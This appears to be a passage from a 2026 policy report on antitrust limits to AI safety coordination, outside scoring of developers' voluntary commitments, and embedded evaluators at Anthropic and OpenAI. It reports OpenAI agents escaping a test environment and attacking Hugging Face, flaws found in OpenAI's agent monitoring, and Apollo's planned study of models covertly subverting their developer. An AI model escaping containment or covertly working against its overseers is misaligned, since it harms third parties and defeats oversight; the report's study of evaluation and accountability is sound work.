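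That had changed by 7 October, when Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators. He described the request as a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, whereas PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* called Amodei's proposal narrow. The two descriptions may refer to different requests, but a waiver limited to safety could still have broad effects if it let the leading companies agree how fast to develop their main products.

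Two former officials also opposed an exemption. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor at the FTC, said existing laws already covered dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who once ran the antitrust division, said legitimate safety work needed no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work". He is probably right about threat reports and joint tests, but that does not answer Amodei's most ambitious proposal, which was to limit the pace of development.

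### Whether a waiver would protect the leaders

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the demand for an exemption "a ruse". According to PYMNTS, lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies also asked whether a waiver would strengthen the largest developers.

The answer depends on whom the limits cover. Newcomers will suffer most if every developer must pass expensive checks designed by the leaders, but smaller developers gain time to catch up if only the most capable models must wait. In an essay that Felstead discusses, the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's policy arm, warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. A leader could use that warning to argue for limits on the developers behind it as well. An official considering a waiver would therefore need to know who designs the limits,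 whom they bind and when they expire.

### The routes already available

Miller argues that developers have more room for joint safety work than one would think from the debate over an antitrust waiver. The existing legal routes offer some protection, but mostly for activities that already carried fairly little antitrust risk.

A company can describe its plans to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states publicly whether it currently intends to sue. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions. Several of the Chamber's experts favoured these tools, and one stressed that responses should be prompt. A favourable letter would be valuable to developers planning a common test method. But the department can change its mind, and its letter does not stop state governments or private plaintiffs from suing.

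In April 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC said in a joint statement that properly designed exchanges of cyber-threat information were unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. An article on Mondaq describes the statement as a useful model for AI. The statement covers material such as threat signatures and defensive measures, not prices, output or strategic plans, so extending it to AI would help developers warn each other about stolen models but would not help them agree to a joint slowdown.

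The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint research and production ventures. If the participants notify the authorities in time, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses instead of triple damages. A shared laboratory for safety research could qualify. But the Act generally excludes agreements that restrict participants' other research, as a pacing agreement would.

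Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, want to go further. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) describes their bill of 23 July as a safe harbour for developers that share threat information and coordinate defences in good faith. The bill, which Google supports, would cover model theft, cyber-attacks, biological and other weapons, and "loss of operational control" over advanced AI. It would exclude price-fixing, boycotts and other anticompetitive conduct unrelated to genuine security threats.

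The clause on loss of control might protect developers that pause similar models after an accident such as the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. A general slowdown would be much harder to fit within the bill, which its sponsors promoted as a way to stay ahead of China.

There is no public confirmation that the antitrust exemption has become law. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year. Schiff and Banks filed an amendment to that bill on 13 July, which may be the same provision, but the Senate did not adopt it that day (Congressional Record, 2026). Lawmakers were still pressing for changes to the defence bill in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame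 and colleagues, 2026).

New guidance may be more likely than a broad exemption. The Justice Department and the FTC have opened an inquiry into guidance on collaboration among competitors, and Woodward said the administration was considering updating the cyber-security guidance. Most of the Chamber's experts opposed an exemption, but many welcomed guidance. One of them argued that agencies can withdraw outdated guidance more easily than Congress can repeal a law, though this makes guidance less attractive to a developer planning a two-year commitment.

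### What a government host changes

A government host makes a federal lawsuit less likely, since the Justice Department would be embarrassed to prosecute companies for a promise they made at the White House. An official can also keep prices and launch dates off the agenda. Competitors may jointly ask a government for legislation, even if it would slow all of them down, because US courts generally protect lobbying from antitrust claims.

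A government host can't make an unlawful agreement lawful just by attending. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies accused of propping up petrol prices argued that officials had known about their scheme. The Supreme Court held that officials' knowledge or tacit approval gave the companies no immunity.

State governments can also pursue an antitrust case after Washington settles. When the Justice Department settled its monopoly case against the concert company Live Nation in 2026, a group of states continued the case, and a jury found that the company had broken the law. States could likewise sue AI developers that relied on a friendly administration. King Charles cannot waive American law, nor can President Macron waive EU competition law for the signatories of the Paris Call.

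A host that uses legal powers can do much more. The Defense Production Act allows the US president to sponsor voluntary agreements for national defence, and companies that follow an approved agreement have a defence against antitrust claims. The White House Accord is not known to rest on this power. Felstead prefers a statute that requires developers to stop at specified thresholds, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy, although the promise would then no longer be voluntary.

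### Legal limits and deterrence

None of the texts produced by convenings since 2023 sets a joint pace of development. They mostly call for each company to test, publish, manage its own risks or hire an auditor, which carries little antitrust risk. Competition law therefore doesn't explain why the Accord originally had no dates or why it lets companies keep audit reports private. The signatories could have been much more precise about dates and audit disclosure without restricting anyone's output.

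Competition law is an obstacle for developers who want to jointly limit releases or the pace of development. Uncertainty probably deters them most from agreements that are neither clearly lawful nor clearly unlawful, such as a common release threshold triggered by an independent auditor. A lawyer could defend that arrangement but couldn't promise to win, and Felstead argues that such doubts already discourage cooperation on safety.

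Developers can also use doubt about the law as an excuse. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which supports the Banks–Schiff bill, said that companies able to coordinate without legal risk would "lose the excuse for staying silent". The talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind show that the risk does not prevent all cooperation. Developers that say antitrust law prevents a common release threshold could submit a draft to the Justice Department for a business review. A refusal would support their case for a waiver, and a favourable reply would remove one reason not to sign.

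## What outside scoring shows about kept and broken commitments

Most promises developers have made since 2023 concern what each company does on its own, so competition law gave them little reason to break one. Outsiders have tried to find out whether companies kept the White House commitments of July 2023, an accord on elections from February 2024 and the Seoul commitments of May 2024. None could inspect a company or demand its records. They relied mostly on what the companies published or wrote in reply to questions, which limits what their scores can prove.

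### Sixteen companies and 30 questions

Seven companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed that September, and Apple in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores all 16 companies on each. A company earns a point for each indicator that its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, show it met.

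| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for dangers, with outside experts | 3 | 35% |
| Share information on risks with companies and governments | 4 | 50% |
| Protect unreleased model weights | 3 | 17% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Help users recognise AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on capabilities, limits and proper uses | 7 | 64% |
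| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Apply AI to society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). No other company got more than 53%. Apple got 4 points (13%).

The Wang and colleagues paper gives three averages across all companies: 52% in the abstract of the first version, 54% in the abstract of the conference version, and 53.3% in the main text of both. The companies' scores didn't change between versions. The results table in the first version adds up to 251 of 480 possible points, or 52.3%, so 52% is the best of the three. If each of the eight commitments counts equally, the average falls to 48%, partly because public reporting, where companies do fairly well, has the most indicators and so loses weight.

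Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each got two of the three points, Amazon and Google got one each, and the other eleven companies got none. That averages 17%. The main text also gives 22.9%, which can't be right, because the average can't be higher than 21% if eleven companies score zero and none scores above two-thirds.

The 92% average score for AI-generated audio and images overstates the industry's performance, because half of the companies don't make models that produce either, and Wang and colleagues gave them the points automatically. The eight that do make such models averaged 84%, still the best result for any commitment.

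### How Adobe's tests scored zero

In 2023 the companies promised to do internal red-teaming, in which staff attack their own model to find its weaknesses. The tests were to cover areas including misuse, societal risks and national security. Wang and colleagues turned this promise into a simple indicator of whether a company does internal red-teaming.

They searched each company's documents by hand and then used an AI search tool to find more. For Adobe they found a description of internal red-teaming and security tests on Firefly, its image generator. But the description didn't make clear which areas of risk the tests covered, so Adobe got no point.

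One more sentence in that document might have raised Adobe's total from 11 points (37%) to 12 (40%) without any change to the tests. Adobe may also have left the areas out because it hadn't tested them, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two possibilities.

Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (76%), and the whole team discussed the rest. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, though two people scoring by coin toss would agree about half the time. The team attributes much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording. If two researchers with the same documents disagree on a quarter of the scores, a developer and its critics are likely to disagree on more, because they also have a stake in the result.

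### Publishing and doing

Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required the companies to publish anything. But the scores depend on what companies published, so a company could get a point for a policy it ignores, or score zero for an insider-threat detection programme it never mentioned. Anthropic is the only company with a point for the insider-threat indicator, because its security standard mentions such a programme, though OpenAI may well have one too.

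Security can be a legitimate reason not to disclose information, but Wang and colleagues note that each of the three points for protecting model weights went to at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more without much danger.

Evidence from other sources sometimes conflicts with these scores. A year after the first companies signed, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reported criticism from Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses developers. He said OpenAI's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for the commitment that covers bug bounties. OpenAI may have changed the programme by the end of 2024, or the assessors may have interpreted the promise differently. Stein-Perlman thought the wording so vague that a bounty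 excluding many model issues arguably complied.

OpenAI also got full marks for red-teaming. According to a Washington Post article that Transformer cites, the company rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o in one week, and a whistleblower said staff planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. Wang and colleagues excluded press reports and leaks so that each company would control its own score. That is fair to the companies, but it means a whistleblower's account can't lower a score.

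Wang and colleagues didn't accept every claim. Salesforce cited its bug bounty as evidence that it had kept the fourth commitment, but got no point because it never specified that the bounty covered its AI systems. The researchers did credit any constructive step, even by a company that also acted against the commitment. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

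The scores are therefore better evidence of whether outsiders can tell that a company is keeping a promise than of whether it is keeping it. On that reading, outsiders at the end of 2024 could find adequate public evidence that the companies were keeping about half of their promises.

### The Munich election accord

The Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) was a response to a year in which more than 40 countries were due to vote. Technology companies promised, among other things, to help detect and label deceptive AI content about elections. Three months later, CyberScoop reported that policymakers and researchers had not seen enough concrete action.

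The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, reviewed the results after a year in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), which covers 27 signatories and eight commitments. The companies had three chances to report: a letter from Senator Mark Warner in May 2024, an update on the accord's website that September, and a request from the Center in December. About 85% of the companies gave Warner some information, but only 12 answered the Center. Across all three chances, the companies addressed an average of 66% of the commitments.

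The Center accepted the companies' accounts as true and rated how complete and specific they were, so a company's rating could depend on which of its accounts the Center read. In its update for the website, Google wrote only that it supported media literacy efforts, and the Center rated its promise to educate the public as partially met. In its letter to Senator Warner, Google described the same work in more detail, including €25 million of funding, and the Center rated the promise as met.

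Many of the bad ratings reflect missing reports. In the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), 65.5% of the "not met" ratings went to companies that had filed no report, according to the method appendix. Some of these companies may have done the work. But signatories to the accord had promised transparency to the public, so a company that ignored all three requests had neglected at least that promise.

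The Center also found no direct evidence that AI disinformation had changed the result of a major election in 2024. This is little evidence that the accord worked, because the Center would have found the same thing if the threat had been smaller than people feared.

The Center's December letter also asked companies about the White House commitments, although its published ratings cover only the Munich accord. It requested a response to each commitment, and the Center published the replies from Amazon and Google. Schrantz (2025), who answered for Amazon, listed red-teaming, industry partnerships and watermarks but did not go through the commitments one by one. Google did, and cited its signature on the Seoul commitments as progress on its 2023 promise to share information. If new promises count as progress on old ones, a company could report progress without sharing any information.

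### The frameworks promised at Seoul

The Seoul signatories promised to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025. In September 2024, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted only four companies with a framework. Several more appeared around the time of the summit. xAI did not release its final version until August 2025, so between four and eleven of the current signatories had a finished framework by the deadline. The number was probably close to eleven.

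METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, shows that 12 of the 20 signatories have published:

- **Published:** Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.
- **Partial substitutes:** IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on devices.
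- **Nothing:** 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* also counts twelve. 01.AI and MiniMax can argue that they haven't broken the promise, since the text set no separate deadline for companies that joined late. The other four companies in the last group missed a clear deadline.

The published frameworks vary greatly in what they commit a company to do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%.

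The companies never promised at Seoul to meet the standards of the nuclear industry, so these low scores don't mean that they broke their commitments. But some of the criteria overlap with the Seoul text, which called for each company to define when a severe risk becomes intolerable. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition.

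Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best clause that any of the twelve companies had written for each criterion. A convener could use this result, since a developer would find it hard to call a clause unworkable when a rival has already adopted it.

The review has weaknesses. Stelling and colleagues disclose that their employer, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, the company in third place. They judge only the text of each framework, which explains why their ranking differs from others. They give Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, which considers a company's wider safety work, gives Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. The review's scores also predate the new version of Anthropic's framework, released in February 2026.

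A good framework may still not affect what a company does. xAI fairly clearly breached its framework's commitment to share evaluation results. Stelling and colleagues note that the company released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and tests.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is harder to judge. Google opened the model to the public in March 2025, called the release experimental and published a first model card in April. Critics saw a broken promise because people were already using the model. But neither the White House text nor the Seoul text sets a deadline for such reports, so Google could say that its report was on the way. If either text had required a report on the day of release, the only question left would have been whether an experimental release counts.

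### Whether the promises changed anything

A company can fully keep a promise by promising what it already does. Google told the Brennan Center that its 2023 commitments were "building on work that we started back in 2014". In July 2023, the companies also promised to establish or join a forum for sharing safety practices, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum that same month. They had probably begun planning it before they made the promise.

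The study by Wang and colleagues doesn't separate what companies did after signing from what they were already doing. Its automated search covered each company's actions since the beginning of 2023, so the results could include work from six months before the first companies signed, and 18 months before Apple did. To measure the effect of signing, a researcher would need scores from before and after. If OpenAI had already earned 22 of its 25 points by June 2023, for example, the commitments could have added at most three. Nobody appears to have scored the companies at that time.

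A company's score seems to depend more on what kind of company it is than on when it signed. According to Wang and colleagues, the seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69% and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6%, a gap that two extra months can't explain. Six of the seven early signatories were members of the Frontier Model Forum by the end of 2024, and most of them are very large companies with staff to write safety documents. Inflection, the only early signatory outside the Forum, scored 37%, which is below the September group's average. Wang and colleagues also suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better.

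All 16 companies in their study signed, so it can't compare signatories with other companies. The Seoul record allows a rough comparison. Twelve of 20 signatories have published a framework, while Alibaba and DeepSeek, which did not sign, have published none. But the three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI) haven't published one either, so a company's home country predicts whether it has published a framework at least as well as its signature does.

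The timing of the frameworks is better evidence that a commitment changed something. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs before the Seoul summit, and Magic published its own before it signed, so the commitment can't explain those three. But eight of the twelve appeared after September 2024, several close to the deadline. Some of these companies might have published anyway, perhaps because they expected regulation, but so many probably wouldn't have chosen the same few weeks without the summit.

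The later frameworks also score lower. The four companies that already had a framework in September 2024 average 24.5% in the scores by Stelling and colleagues, while the other eight average 16%. Part of this difference may be because the early four have had more time to revise theirs. A deadline seems to have been enough to make companies publish a document, but it didn't ensure that the document would constrain them much.

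The effect of the Seoul promise will now be harder to isolate, because California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for a violation. A developer that publishes or improves its framework may now be doing so to obey the law.

### Easy promises and hard ones

The scores for individual indicators suggest that the promises nearly every company kept have something in common. The framework count in this table comes from METR, and the rest comes from Wang and colleagues.

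| Promise | Companies with evidence | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Report what a model can do | 16 of 16 | Publication, which also advertises the model |
| Join a forum on safety practices | 16 of 16 | One public act |
| Publish a safety framework | 12 of 20 | One public act, with some work |
| Test for every listed risk | 2 of 16 | Costly tests for each new model |
| Share non-public information with government | 2 of 16 | Continuing work out of public view |
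| Run an insider-threat programme | 1 of 16 | Costly, continuing work out of public view |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 of 16 | Public and fairly cheap work |

Companies mostly kept promises that required a cheap, public act, especially a one-time one. All 16 companies got the point for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. There is much less evidence that they did expensive, ongoing internal work.

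The last row doesn't fit. Many companies publish material about AI for the general public, so the scorers may have set an unusually high standard there. Bug bounties don't fit well either. Half of the companies scored zero on that commitment, even though companies have good reason to advertise a bounty, since outsiders can't claim a reward they don't know about.

A more serious problem with the pattern is that a method counting only public evidence will always give low scores to work the public can't see, even if every company does it diligently. The table alone therefore can't show that companies neglect their promises to do such work.

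Other evidence suggests that some of the neglect is real. The White House text mentions tests of whether a model can copy itself. Stein-Perlman told Transformer that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to run them. Meta's spokesperson confirmed that the company did not test specifically for this, but said that it assessed its models' autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be a precursor. Because Meta confirmed that it did not run the test, a lack of disclosure can't explain the gap in its case. The long delay in giving the British government the access promised at Bletchley also suggests real neglect.

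The model of repeated competition would predict this, because a skipped internal test is harder to detect than a missing framework and saves the developer more. A drafter can make commitments more likely to be kept by pairing each piece of hidden work with a public act. For instance, if a developer must publish a model card with every release, outsiders still can't see the tests, but they can see when the card is missing, as they did with Grok 4.

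## How outside evaluators check a developer from the inside

Even when a developer publishes a model card, outsiders have to trust that its staff ran the tests. An embedded evaluator could read the test logs and question the people who ran them. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to admit such evaluators, but on very different terms.

### What an inside check needs

Suppose a developer promises to monitor every AI agent it uses internally. To check this, an evaluator needs the monitoring logs and a separate record of which agents ran, because the logs can't show an agent that nobody monitored. The evaluator also needs to talk to engineers, one of whom may remember that the monitor was off for a weekend. If there is a gap, the evaluator needs the right to publish the finding, and somebody has to make the developer fix the problem. The developer has influence over the evaluation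 from the start, because it usually chooses the evaluator and may also pay it.

METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how these steps can fail. METR (2026) had access to two versions of the model and to the model's unedited reasoning. But it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published summary. Readers can't tell whether METR would have written something harsher without that condition.

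After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, researchers from two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated at OpenAI's offices. They had planned for two days but needed six, over three visits. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they pointed out gaps. They also had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports their warning that these agents had significantly worse judgement than human researchers.

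A pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August offered deeper access but less freedom to publish. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to test the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. They could read internal code and talk to some technical staff, but they had escorts on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the building. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that OpenAI received 61 pages, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose any redactions. OpenAI later told the evaluators it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

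### METR's terms at Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR more freedom in the arrangement it announced on 15 October 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. An engineer who remembers the weekend without monitoring could presumably tell them about it. This is still weaker than the right to private staff interviews that METR had asked developers for a day earlier.

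Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the withheld information.

Press reports differ on what the categories restrict. According to Reuters, METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. According to a shorter version of the story on CNA, Anthropic can remove much the same material from a report. The difference matters most for architecture. METR may miss a risk that comes from a model's design if it can't examine the design, whereas a limit only on writing about the design would still let it warn the public that the risk exists.

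METR is at the highest of three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed; the evaluator can publicly dispute redactions | None named |
| 3 | Close to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 | METR |

SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards.

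Faculty is the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and its position is less clear. In September Anthropic called Faculty its first embedded evaluator, whose work would include model evaluations and adversarial tests, but the two hadn't settled what Faculty could see or how it would report. In October Anthropic said that its partnerships other than METR's were at an early stage and came with more limited rights, so Faculty had fewer rights than METR at that point.

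Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work. New evaluators will probably make mistakes, and Anthropic's comments would help correct them. But Anthropic could comment on a draft without the power to block publication.

### What readers can learn from a redacted report

METR does not seem to have published anything from the embedding yet. As of 23 November, its list of publications included no report that METR presented as coming from the embedding. Two of METR's other reviews of Anthropic show how much a redacted report's value depends on what the developer removes.

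In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. The review had five redactions, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR noted that one of these four passages was commercially sensitive but contained no intellectual property. It thought that publishing the redacted passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without much improving the public's understanding of the risk, though it qualified this judgment for one of them. Readers can't see the redacted text, but they know that an outside evaluator has read it and mostly agrees with leaving it out.

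The redactions in METR's work of 5 November are harder to accept. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR studied about 11 weeks of Anthropic's internal data, interviewed employees, and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. But Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from the AI newsletter thezvi, reports that the missing parts included the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

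Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote "We redacted a lot" in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could help others go faster. The second reason is difficult to dismiss, but it would justify redacting almost any detailed explanation of rapid progress, which outsiders need to judge the risk. McCandlish also said that the work began well before the embedding and was separate from it.

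A commitment can still be verifiable when the public sees a redacted report, as long as an outsider such as METR has the evidence. Readers then rely on METR's word instead of Anthropic's, so METR's independence matters a great deal.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In the announcement, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI promises "deep access" to internal models and systems. Depending on the assessment, this can include source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the responsible engineers. The individual agreements are much narrower than that list, and thezvi reproduces many of their terms.

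| Evaluator | Subject | Reported duration | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Four months | Two reports, with redactions |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not given | Terms not given |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Nothing on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
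| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Not given | Some findings, but mainly work for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR can set its own priorities within the selected reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding some of its behaviour. OpenAI acknowledged that the scope was smaller than METR had proposed. The two have also agreed in principle on a broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not yet settled its scope.

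Apollo has the most detailed published terms. Its team of six will assess four claims about subversion, which here means a model covertly working against its developer's intentions:

- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests do not elicit it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

Logs without an attempt can't prove the third claim, no matter how many there are, though a single logged attempt would refute it. If Apollo reports that it saw no attempts, the strength of that finding will depend on how thoroughly it searched. Apollo has promised to publish its methods and limitations, including questions it couldn't assess, which should help readers judge how thorough the search was. One of its reports will cover training incentives, and the other will cover evaluations, internal use and detectability.

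OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot request a redaction solely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

A stricter rule covers what employees say. If an engineer tells Apollo that her team switched off a monitor for a weekend, Apollo can publish this only after OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from the logs. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, but it can't report what the engineer said. The rule guards against errors, since an engineer can misremember, but it also lets OpenAI keep an accurate account out of the report if no document supports it.

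Apollo may not hear from that engineer. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo's team can talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to more people. That helps an assessor who already knows whom to ask for, but not an employee who wants to raise a problem without her employer knowing.

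OpenAI had fired three employees in the autumn for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed that this was the reason. Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak. If staff are afraid to talk, evaluators who depend on interviews will learn less.

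### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's pledge

In September, Sam Altman endorsed Dario Amodei's call for embedded evaluators and promised that OpenAI's would have "employee-like access". Critics see the November terms as a retreat from that promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. thezvi adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Before his dismissal, Balesni had asked colleagues why evaluators were still negotiating small improvements in access when Altman had already promised much more, and he said nobody had a good answer.

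OpenAI presents the agreements as a first phase. It says that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce plans a second assessment with access to more models, which gives this some support.

The critics are right about the access so far, since Apollo's team needs approval to message an employee and a colleague would not. It is less certain that OpenAI has broken the pledge, because Altman is not known to have set a date or said which parts of an employee's access the evaluators would get. "Employee-like" is hard to verify for the same reason as "robust" in the White House Accord.

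The lack of standards is only a partial excuse. In January, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) noted that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without saying what that means, and they proposed a way to classify types and levels of access. That month the audit institute AVERI defined four AI Assurance Levels, which MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes. OpenAI could have adopted or adapted one of these schemes to show readers how far its evaluators' access fell short of an employee's.

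OpenAI can more easily argue that the agreements support its commitments under the Accord, as it did in its announcement. The Accord's auditor clause does not mention Slack. So a company can comply with a weak joint text while falling short of a stronger promise its chief executive made alone.

### Who controls the evaluator

Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October Anthropic had apparently become more flexible with some evaluators.

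Both companies objected to this account. Anthropic said the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that its previous evaluators had controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over full reports, and that its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose major redactions. OpenAI evidently made an exception for the summer pilot, in which METR and Redwood had no independent right to disclose such redactions.

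Developers have reason to worry about leaks. An evaluator who has worked at two rivals could carry one company's methods to the other, even unintentionally. Thieves also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to its account for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had not reached anything sensitive. One measure under discussion in October was having company employees watch the embedded teams at work. That might prevent theft, but it would discourage frank conversation.

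Evaluators had already set out their minimum conditions in a public letter in September. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field. The signatories asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Protection from retaliation matters most to evaluators with commercial ties to the developer, because they could lose a contract after an unwelcome report.

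In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) argue that many evaluators are small enough to become dependent on the companies they assess. They also warn about evaluators who own shares in a developer or hope to work there later, and cite research that found such incentives biased financial audits in management's favour. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but Goodfire's work at OpenAI is mainly for the company's own researchers and looks more like a technical service than an audit.

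METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though developers give it model access and free usage. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. METR and Redwood acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced some of their judgement calls in their Hugging Face report. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI, but stood by their findings. Donations can't remove this dependence on developers, because OpenAI can refuse future access regardless of who funds the work.

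There is also good evidence that an evaluator can criticise its host and still return. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, it objected to the sample size and framing of a staff survey. Five months after the review was published, Anthropic gave METR more access than any other evaluator had.

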